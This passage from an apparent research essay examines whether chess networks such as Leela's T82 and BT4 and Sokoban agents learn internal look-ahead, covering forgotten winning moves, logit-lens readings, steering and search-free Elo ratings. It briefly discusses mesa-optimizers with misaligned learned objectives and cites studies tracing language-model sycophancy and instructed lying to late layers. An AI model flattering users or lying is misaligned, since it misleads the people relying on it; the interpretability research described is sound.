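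For now, these networks are best described as evaluating candidate moves in parallel and looking a few moves ahead along some of them. This may be a narrow form of internal search, but the evidence neither establishes that nor refutes Byrnes's suspicion that such networks contain no planner.

### Why this matters for the term "mesa-optimizer"

To count as a mesa-optimizer, a network must score possibilities by applying an objective represented within the network. Scoring alternatives in parallel is not enough, or every image classifier would qualify, since it scores all its labels and outputs the highest.

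In Leela, the natural candidate for that objective is the predicted game result. The value network computes it for the current position, but the policy network does not seem to rank moves by it consistently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines forgotten puzzles, where a middle layer has the solution but the final output does not. In these puzzles, the value network rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy network's chosen move 97.0 percent of the time. Those ratings come from running the network separately on each of the two positions. A policy network that made the same comparison internally would have solved nearly all of these puzzles.

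The distinction matters in practice because Hubinger and colleagues worried about networks whose learned objective differs from the training objective. Such a network could competently pursue the wrong objective in unfamiliar situations, whereas a collection of heuristics is more likely to fail in scattered ways. Jenner told Filan that if researchers could locate planning inside a network, it might be an especially important place to study or intervene. A mesa-optimizer would also have an objective to locate. In the missed-mate case, however, the choice depends on bishop control, rook coverage and an irrelevant pawn, and there is no sign so far of a single objective that ranks the alternatives. T82 and BT4 have learned look-ahead, but the evidence does not show that either is a mesa-optimizer.

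## When the network finds the winning move and then rejects it

Look-ahead inside a network affects play only if the network's output follows it. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek tested this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (revised 2026) and found thousands of "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move is T82's top choice at a middle layer but not in its final output. This suggests another version of the 2019 prediction, in which a network that works with external search still looks ahead but relies less on the result when choosing a move.

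### Reading a policy from every layer

To track how T82's move probabilities change from layer to layer, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a method from research on language models. It passes the activations after a middle layer straight to the part of the network that computes move probabilities, skipping the later layers. The result is the policy T82 would have if the later layers added nothing.

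Because T82 rescales its activations after every addition, Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of the later layers to zero but kept their rescaling steps. They also dropped the constants that these steps add. Keeping the constants changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

The policies from different layers then played each other from 200 openings, once with each color, always choosing their top move.

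| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the normal output) | 2,268 |

The rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 points over the last three layers. This second rise begins at layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 passes information about the third move to the first move's square. The last layer alone adds almost 600 points, enough for an expected score of about 97 percent against the policy one layer earlier. So although the last layer replaces the correct move with a wrong one in some puzzles, it greatly improves T82's play overall.

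*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some language models, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. Poor decoding could therefore partly explain the low ratings of T82's middle layers. The tuned lens avoids this problem by training a translation for each layer, but because the translation learns to reproduce the final output, it would tend to remove the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study.

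### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles, but kept the forgotten puzzles instead of the solved ones. T82 also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent after the earlier moves were played, so it can play the rest of the winning line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solved.

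In one position, Black can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen on f1. T82 instead retreats the queen to c8, which loses.

| Policy read after | Queen sacrifice on f1 | Queen retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Early layers favor captures of all kinds, and the sacrifice captures a piece, so the 45.7 percent at layer 0 is not a sign of look-ahead. The same could be true of many forgotten puzzles, since 98.3 percent of their solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, T82 replaces that first move with a quiet one. A winning move may therefore rank first at some layer because of a crude preference, and showing that T82 calculated it requires further evidence.

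Forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela networks. Sandmann and colleagues intervened only on T82, mostly on its original version, which takes the game history as input.

### Evidence that look-ahead still works

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the activation-patching experiments of Jenner and colleagues on forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and the effect again shifted to the first move's square after layer 11. The method works on these puzzles because T82 still gives the correct move some probability, which the researchers can lower by damaging whatever supports it.

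Look-ahead counted as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95 percent of the same patches on random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9 percent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Part of this gap probably comes from the positions, because probes of a network with random parameters also did worse on forgotten puzzles.

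One entry in attention head L12H12 links the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting it lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of forgotten puzzles. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, the cut lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8 percent to 1.0 percent. In 61.6 percent of puzzles, this entry mattered more than the head's other 4,095 entries together.

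To test whether look-ahead produced the solution before T82 dropped it, Sandmann and colleagues made the same cut but read the policy after layer 13 instead of at the final output. They used the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at that point.

| Entries cut | Correct move loses first place at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| L12H12, third move's square to first move's | 29.9% |
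| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The other entry in L12H12 with the most attention | 5.8% |
| The third-to-first entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The other entry with the most attention in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

L13H3, one of the heads in which Cruz had found similar behavior, partly does the same job as L12H12. The controls fairly often displace the correct move from first place because its lead is usually small, with a median probability of only 39 percent.

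Look-ahead therefore helped produce the intermediate solution in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because information about the third move can reach the first move's square by other routes. But only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles still have the correct move ranked first at layer 13. In the others, the correct move lost first place earlier, and some of those solutions may have come from the early preference for captures. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that T82 computes the correct solution but does not use it. Their evidence supports this for many forgotten puzzles, but not all.

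The value network gives another reason for caution. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is 75.6 percent after the correct move but only 21.6 percent in the puzzle position itself, compared with 63.0 percent for solved puzzles. The 21.6 percent is close to the 23.0 percent obtained by averaging the value network's estimates after every legal move, weighted by the probability T82 gives each move. More than half of that 23.0 percent comes from the small probability left on the solution.

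But the value network learns from games played with search, and a program with search would usually find the solution and win. So the network's estimate is too low for the kind of play it is supposed to predict. One explanation is that the two networks share their last layers, so the change in those layers affects both outputs.

### A late shift toward safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers contain safety priors, which are learned preferences for moves that protect the king and limit the opponent's threats. These usually lead to good moves but can outweigh a correct calculation when a sacrifice wins.

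To measure such preferences, they used evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an older version whose programmers wrote separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For a term c, a position s and the policy π_ℓ read after layer ℓ, they computed

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where s_m is the position after move m. If a layer gives 70 percent to a move that improves king safety by 0.4 pawns and 30 percent to one that worsens it by 0.2, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22.

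Across 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 onward, the preference shifted steadily toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. These were ordinary game positions rather than puzzles, so the shift is a general feature of T82's last layers. On its own, it does not show that favoring safety causes the network to forget winning moves.

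Sandmann and colleagues changed the preference directly. They calculated which direction in the activations most increases a given preference in the final policy, averaging over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares. They then steered the network by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer. The strongest effect came from steering T82 at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, with a change half as large as the average activation vector.

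On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised T82's solve rate from 88.6 percent to 92.4 percent. With steering, T82 solved 519 additional puzzles but failed on 129 it had solved before. To avoid overstating the gain, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, over 200 random splits. The best setting also recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles outside this collection.

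Fifty random directions, with their strengths tuned in the same way, did substantially worse, so the improvement does not come from disturbing the network in general. A preference for particular types of moves explains only part of the improvement. Terms that separate captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves more sharply tend to steer better, but three of the four safety terms improved the results by clearly more than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers.

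Steering also works in early layers. Steering T82 toward exposing the opponent's king at layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1 percent, although the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the correct move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds arose in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the later override, which is good evidence for the proposed cause.

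But steering does more than restore forgotten solutions. At the layer 13 setting, it solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the general collection, and also 34.4 percent of those whose solution no layer had ranked first. Puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions, so a push toward aggressive moves will solve some of them whether or not T82 had found the answer. For the same reason, the 129 regressions on puzzles don't reliably show how much the change would hurt T82 in ordinary games, where caution is more often right.

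### What training would have rewarded

The policy network learns to match the search's visit counts, so a low probability for the solution may be correct if the search would also give that move few visits. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every puzzle with the settings that had produced T82's training data, including the random noise at the root. They let each search continue until further visits barely changed the distribution, which took a median of 861 visits on forgotten puzzles.

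| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of visits on the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Solution has the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability of the solution at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution in the output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Visit-count loss at layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Visit-count loss of the output | 2.223 | 0.523 |

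If a typical forgotten puzzle had occurred in training, the target probability for the solution would have been about 0.93, and T82's probability about 0.16. The gradient p − π would have been −0.77, a strong push to raise the move's score, about as large as the one for the knight sacrifice in the earlier invented example. In 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles, the policy at layer 13 has a lower loss under the training objective than the final output, so the last layer makes these predictions worse.

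Sandmann and colleagues note that these positions most likely never occurred in training. They attribute the error to generalization, in that T82 learned a preference that works on its training positions and applies it to positions where it fails. Training may have kept that preference because the last layer increases the loss by about 0.5 on forgotten puzzles but decreases it by about the same amount on solved ones, which are nearly three times as numerous. This comparison is rough because the puzzles were grouped by the network's final output. The tournament result, which does not depend on that grouping, also shows that the last layer is very useful on average.

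### How much search it takes to recover the move

In a second experiment, Sandmann and colleagues ran the Leela engine on the forgotten puzzles with its normal playing settings and a node limit. They also tested a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 but keeps the normal value network.

| Nodes | Solved with the normal policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
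| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

At one node the engine plays the policy network's top move, so the zero in the first row follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle. The error disappears quickly with more search, because the policy network usually gives the solution enough probability for the search to try it early, and the value network is much better at judging the resulting position. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, the value network gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 98.9 percent chance of losing after the retreat. Once the search has tried both moves, these evaluations clearly favor the sacrifice.

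At 8 nodes, the override still lowers the engine's solve rate by 21.6 percentage points compared with using the layer 13 policy. On solved puzzles, the last layer helps instead, but this advantage shrinks even faster, as the layer 13 policy goes from solving 76.7 percent of them at one node to 98.6 percent at eight.

The layer 13 results also support the logit lens. If its readings were meaningless, they would be unlikely to guide a search to the correct move faster than the normal output does.

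### Does external search suppress the use of look-ahead?

Search corrects the error during play, which fits the idea that external search suppresses the network's use of look-ahead but not the look-ahead itself. A search of 128 nodes corrects the error 92 percent of the time, so it does little harm to an engine that searches thousands of positions per move. If T82's training depended on how well it played with search, it would have done little to make the last layers use the result of the look-ahead.

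The visit-count loss does not account for any later search, and the target experiment shows that this loss would have strongly favored the solution. The training objective therefore does not reward T82 for calculating a winning sacrifice and then leaving the search to play it.

External search could still have contributed through the positions it produced. In Leela's self-play games, both sides search, so they probably avoid most blunders that allow a short forced win. Lichess puzzles come from games in which such blunders are common. If winning sacrifices are rare in the training games, and the search refutes most unsound ones, the network would learn that caution is usually better. This is a plausible explanation of the safety priors, but Sandmann and colleagues did not test it. Researchers could test it by counting positions with winning sacrifices in the training data, or by training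 a second network with the same search targets on positions from human games.

The search could also affect the networks through developers' choices. Developers who compare networks with the search running would hardly notice the override, because at 800 nodes it worsens results by less than one percentage point even on the puzzles where it occurs. This could explain why the error survives from one Leela network to the next, but not how it arises. They would also miss most of what the last layer gains on solved puzzles in the same tests.

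Sandmann and colleagues argue that overrides do not require search. Almost every model learns by minimizing its average error with one set of parameters for all inputs, so it acquires preferences that are right on average. An override can occur wherever such a preference conflicts with a calculation and the late layers resolve the conflict. The error would be more visible in a model that runs without search, because nothing corrects its output.

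Studies of language models provide some support. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studied models that read examples with false answers before answering a question. Where the examples did the most harm, as in GPT-J, switching off only the late attention heads restored almost as much accuracy as reading the answer from an earlier layer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) traced sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's opinion, to late layers, and tested the cause by copying late activations between runs with and without the opinion. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes of two models suggested that an instruction to lie changes the choice of word at a late stage without erasing the facts, though they could not establish the cause.

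These cases show that late layers can override an earlier answer in models without an external search. They are only partly comparable to T82, because their prompts encourage the false answer. A model that continues a list of wrong answers with another wrong one may be predicting the text correctly, and a model that lies on instruction is doing what the user asked. A forgotten puzzle has no such prompt, and T82's training target would have favored the move the network rejects.

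On this evidence, external search hides the override during play but probably does not cause it through the training objective. It could still contribute through the training positions. A comparison with a chess transformer of similar size and strength that never used MCTS in training or play would help test this. If forgotten puzzles are just as common in that network, external search is unlikely to be the cause.

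## How strongly the networks play with the search removed

T82's last layers reject some winning moves, but its policy network still plays strong chess without search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports an early measurement of such play in this family of programs, from a tournament that included AlphaGo Zero's network with and without tree search. Without search, the network played the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

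| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

A single forward pass was thus almost as good as AlphaGo Fan, which searched for five seconds per move on 176 graphics processors. The 89-point difference corresponds to an expected score of about 37 percent for the network. But AlphaGo Zero's own search added 2,130 points, which under the Elo formula corresponds to about one win in 200,000 games for the network alone against the full system.

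In the 2019 forum discussion, Hubinger guessed that AlphaZero without MCTS would be very good at chess but not superhuman, about as strong as an International Master. International Master is the title below grandmaster and normally requires an over-the-board rating of 2400, compared with 2500 for a grandmaster.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network plays chess without tree search after learning from an engine that uses it. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

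Their largest transformer has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the chance of winning that Stockfish would assign to the move. The prediction is a probability distribution over 128 equal intervals between 0 and 100 percent. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest average predicted chance of winning.

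In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament with AlphaZero, Leela (using the T82 network) and Stockfish, and tested all of them on 10,000 puzzles, which they had to solve from the first move to the last.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
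|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, one-move value lookup | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, one-move value lookup | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

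The transformer finished 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, which implies an expected score of about 9 percent against it. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger network would close this gap. Leela's policy network was about as strong as the transformer, although it used one forward pass per move and the transformer used about 30.

The transformer also had some help from search in its Lichess games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 percent, so the network could not tell a mate in three from a mate in five and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all had predictions above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one that Stockfish rated highest. Stockfish helped only in positions that were already won, but failing to finish such games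 would lower a player's rating.

### One-move value lookup is a search of depth one

A value network evaluates positions but does not propose moves. To play with it alone, a program makes each legal move on an internal board, runs the network on every resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This hand-written procedure is a small external search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes it as emulating "a search of depth 1". Ruoss and colleagues' transformer plays in nearly the same way, except that it receives the move as part of its input and has to compute the move's consequences itself.

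One-move value lookup can make up for a lack of look-ahead in the network. If the value network evaluates each position by looking two moves ahead, the whole program looks three moves ahead. The program also compares the first moves itself, so its success is no evidence that the network compares them internally. Only the policy network's results measure what a single forward pass can do.

In the tournament, value lookup added 126 points to Leela's policy network and 215 to AlphaZero's. A proper search of 400 simulations added 566 and 693 points, so value lookup gave less than a third of the benefit.

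### Leela's later transformer

Monroe and colleagues repeated the tournament with the 191-million-parameter transformer described earlier, which Miłosz and colleagues treat as identical to BT4. They compared it with a 195-million-parameter convolutional network that Leela previously used in competitions. Each pair of players played 200 games, and the ratings' margins of error are 36 to 42 points. Computation is measured in billions of arithmetic operations per move.

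| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, policy network alone | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela transformer, one-move value lookup | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela convolutional network, policy network alone | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela convolutional network, one-move value lookup | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 |
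| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million parameters | 2257 | 92.7% | 215 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |

The Leela transformer's policy network beats the largest DeepMind transformer by 75 points with about 1/56 of the computation. It also beats the convolutional policy network, which is almost the same size, by 278 points. Architecture therefore greatly affects how strongly a network plays without search, as one would expect if information has to cross the board in few steps.

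The estimate of computation for value lookup is probably too low, because Monroe and colleagues assumed 20 legal moves per position. The training data of Ruoss and colleagues contain about 29 evaluations per position, and using that number instead would raise the Leela transformer's figure from 152 to about 220.

A network that solves more puzzles does not always play better. A 6-million-parameter transformer that Monroe and Chalmers tested earlier had a rating of 2105, close to that of the large convolutional policy network, but solved only 65.3 percent of the puzzles. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further on puzzle solutions alone, its accuracy on a larger set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzles test tactics in positions where a winning move exists, and most positions in a game have no such move.

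### Why ratings from different pools do not compare

Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that adding the same number to every Elo rating in a pool changes none of the predicted results. Someone therefore has to fix the scale by choosing a rating for one player.

Ruoss and colleagues set their rating scale by giving the largest transformer the 2299 it had earned against programs on Lichess. If they had used the 2895 it earned against humans, every rating in the tournament would be 596 points higher, and Leela's policy network would be rated 2888. Monroe and colleagues also used 2299, so the two sets of ratings are roughly comparable, though they still depend on the choice of opponents. Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy network at 1620 and its value lookup at 1853, apparently from an earlier version of Ruoss and colleagues' results, whereas the table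 above has 1777 and 1992.

Other scales have no such link. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela engine from an established computer chess list. The 1,070-point difference between 3444 and the 2374 for Leela's transformer without search therefore does not measure how much search adds. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a rating of 1837, measured against Stockfish, for a search-free transformer trained on human games. For the same reason, this rating does not show how far that network is behind Leela's.

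Elo also assumes that if one player beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third by a predictable margin. This can fail even between near-identical networks. One of the networks that Miłosz and colleagues made by training BT4 further was rated half an Elo point below BT4 in their pool, yet scored 53 percent against it over 1,000 games.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the 596-point difference between the transformer's two Lichess ratings. Humans often resign lost positions, but programs play on and benefit when the transformer fails to win from a winning position. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so human and program ratings may no longer be comparable. A chess master who looked at some of the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than humans.

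### The dispute over "grandmaster"

Ruoss and colleagues call their transformer's play grandmaster level because of its 2895 rating, but limit the claim to games against humans. Lin and colleagues use the same term for BT4's policy network and report that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Those wins are weak evidence of grandmaster strength. If expected scores are treated as chances of winning, a player only 200 points stronger than the opponent would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time.

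Miłosz and colleagues call the network that Lin and colleagues studied "master" rather than "grandmaster". They argue that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where each player has hours. Blitz favors the network because humans play better with more time, while a policy network's single pass stays the same. The objection to the label is sound, but it does not affect comparisons between networks in one tournament.

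Hubinger's guess is hard to check for the same reason. AlphaZero's policy network was rated 522 points below the DeepMind transformer in their tournament. If that difference carried over to human opponents on Lichess, the policy network would have a blitz rating of about 2370, and a lower rating over the board. The guess would then be somewhat too high for AlphaZero, though it may be about right for Leela's transformers.

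### Replacing search with training

Jones measured how much additional training it takes to make up for removing search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He then had saved versions of the 9 by 9 networks play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Playing with a one-node tree is close to playing from the policy network alone.

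Training with ten times as much computation reduced the computation needed during play for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of a one-node tree. At this rate, replacing a search that multiplies the computation per move by 500 would require roughly 200 times as much training computation.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training, and he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The toy model represents this difference by dividing by N, the number of situations. Training takes more computation than any single search, but the program can use the result in every later game.

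The rate may be different in chess. Jones's best networks played 9-by-9 Hex almost perfectly, so additional search could improve their play only slightly, which is not true of any chess network. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also rises steadily with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are small games too.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolates from Connect Four and Pentago to larger games. If the same scaling law holds there, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. The paper warns that the games may differ too much for this extrapolation, and notes that small networks have the advantage of taking less time per move. That advantage is especially important for a program that evaluates hundreds of positions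 for each move. External search may therefore reduce learned look-ahead indirectly, by encouraging developers to build networks with less room for it.

### Strength and the remark about search-free chess

The 2019 paper suggested that a DQN that plays chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues resembles this hypothetical DQN because it predicts a value for each move and the program plays the move with the highest value. Unlike the DQN, it uses a separate forward pass for each move and learns from Stockfish's evaluations instead of its own games. It plays well by any ordinary standard, so the paper's suggestion implies that it should search internally.

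The ratings cannot show whether the network looks ahead, but they do rule out a lookup table. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. In the test games, 14.7 percent of positions were, mostly from the opening. Ruoss and colleagues infer that the transformer has learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluations. But a network can approximate the results of a search without carrying out its steps, and a large collection of general patterns would also work in new positions.

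In an experiment closer to the question, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small version of the transformer while keeping the number of parameters constant. More layers allow more sequential computation, which look-ahead requires.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Learned look-ahead could explain the large improvement between 4 and 8 layers, but so could pattern recognition, because later layers can build complicated patterns out of simpler ones. The drop at 4 layers suggests that training runs vary considerably for reasons unrelated to depth. If the network extended a search with each additional layer, accuracy should keep rising beyond 16 layers, unless deep, narrow networks are harder to train.

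Jones's results offer another indirect clue. He thought a sudden jump in strength during training might mean that a network had discovered some key insight, and a general search procedure would be a good candidate. He found no such jumps in Hex. However, his networks played these games with a 64-node search, which could have hidden the benefit of learning to search internally. A network could also learn to look ahead gradually, one type of position at a time.

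### What the network has not absorbed

When the search is about as long as the one used in training, the gap in strength between a policy network and the full program is a fairly exact measure of how far the network is from matching the search. If the network predicted the visit counts perfectly, its top move would always be the search's top move, and the two would play equally well. T82 is 566 points weaker without search than with 400 simulations, so its network is still far from reproducing what a search of that length finds.

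*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* measured this gap over a wider range, using a single network with 6.3 million parameters. The network's training games used 300 to 600 visits per move, and its ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy network alone | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
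| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 visits of search produce half of the total gain. The network learned from searches several times longer than that, but without search it plays about 800 points weaker than it does with 100 visits. A larger network would presumably learn more from those searches. The gains beyond 1,000 visits come from calculation that was never part of the training targets, so the network could not learn it directly.

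Missing look-ahead explains only part of the gap. Some of it comes from winning moves that the network finds and then rejects, though the layers that reject them also add more than a thousand points to T82's strength. Some also comes from training the network to imitate a search and then having it play without one, but Miłosz and colleagues gained at most about 17 points by training BT4 further on games played without search.

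Comparing two networks with and without search gives a rough idea of whether external search duplicates what the better network has learned. T82's policy network was 515 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero's, but with 400 simulations the difference fell to 388. Leela's transformer led the convolutional network by 278 points without search and by 105 to 112 in the full engine, measured over 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Search appears to supply part of what the weaker network lacks, as the substitution effect requires. However, part of the decrease may occur because stronger players draw more often, which narrows Elo differences.

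*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports the opposite trend. A small network trained to imitate a larger one was 176 points weaker when both used 25 searches per move, and 258 points weaker when both used 250. The paper's explanation is that deeper search amplified the advantage of the better move probabilities. The networks in these comparisons differ in all their chess knowledge, including their value networks, so the comparisons cannot isolate the contribution of look-ahead.

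## Networks trained without external search

The weak reading of the 2019 prediction compares look-ahead in networks trained with and without external search, and Leela's networks are examples only of the first kind. Researchers have studied planning without external search most closely in networks that play *Sokoban*, the box-pushing puzzle from the MuZero experiments. The closest example in chess is BT4 after further training by Miłosz and colleagues, who used no search in that training or in play.

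### Planning-like behavior in Sokoban

In *Sokoban*, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 such levels by model-free reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The program has no model of the game to search with and no search results to imitate, so neither training nor play involves search. It earns reward for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, loses a little reward for every step, and learns to repeat actions that brought more reward than its value network had predicted.

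Their main network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory made up of a list of numbers for each grid square at every layer, which it carries over to the next step. The standard version runs its three layers three times before each action, so it does nine layers of computation in sequence per step. Because the memory carries over, the network has had 90 layers of computation to work on a level by its tenth action, whereas T82 has 15 for each chess move and starts afresh on the next.

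Guez and colleagues judged planning by the network's behavior and did not examine its activations. They expected a network that plans to generalize to new levels, learn from little data, and perform better when given more computation time. Several of the networks they compared with the DRC have a planning procedure built into their architecture.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
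|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| Residual network | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which tries out actions in a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM, with a memory that is not laid out as a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, whose structure mirrors a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN, whose structure mirrors a standard planning method | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning scored lower than the general-purpose convolutional ones, but nobody measured whether the built-in procedures reduced the planning that the networks learned themselves.

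To test thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC then solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty, while an LSTM gained nothing. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and found that six thinking steps gave a gain of 4.7 percent. Much of the gain came from avoiding early mistakes. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

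Their network also sometimes delays on its own by walking in a circle near the start of a level, touching no box, although every step reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75 percent of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the network extra computing time, which is hard to explain if it only matches patterns.

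External search can still add to what such networks learn. A nine-layer DRC solved 80 percent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a much smaller DRC solved 94 percent but took 10 hours.

### Plans that researchers can read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the activations of a DRC that solves 97.3 percent of unseen levels. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if any. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The simplest probes use only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. Across the whole board, their predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes trained on the board itself did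 far worse, so the network must have computed most of this information.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and the probe's direction for moving along the long route to the activations at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with ones that used directions from untrained probes.

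| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long path | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

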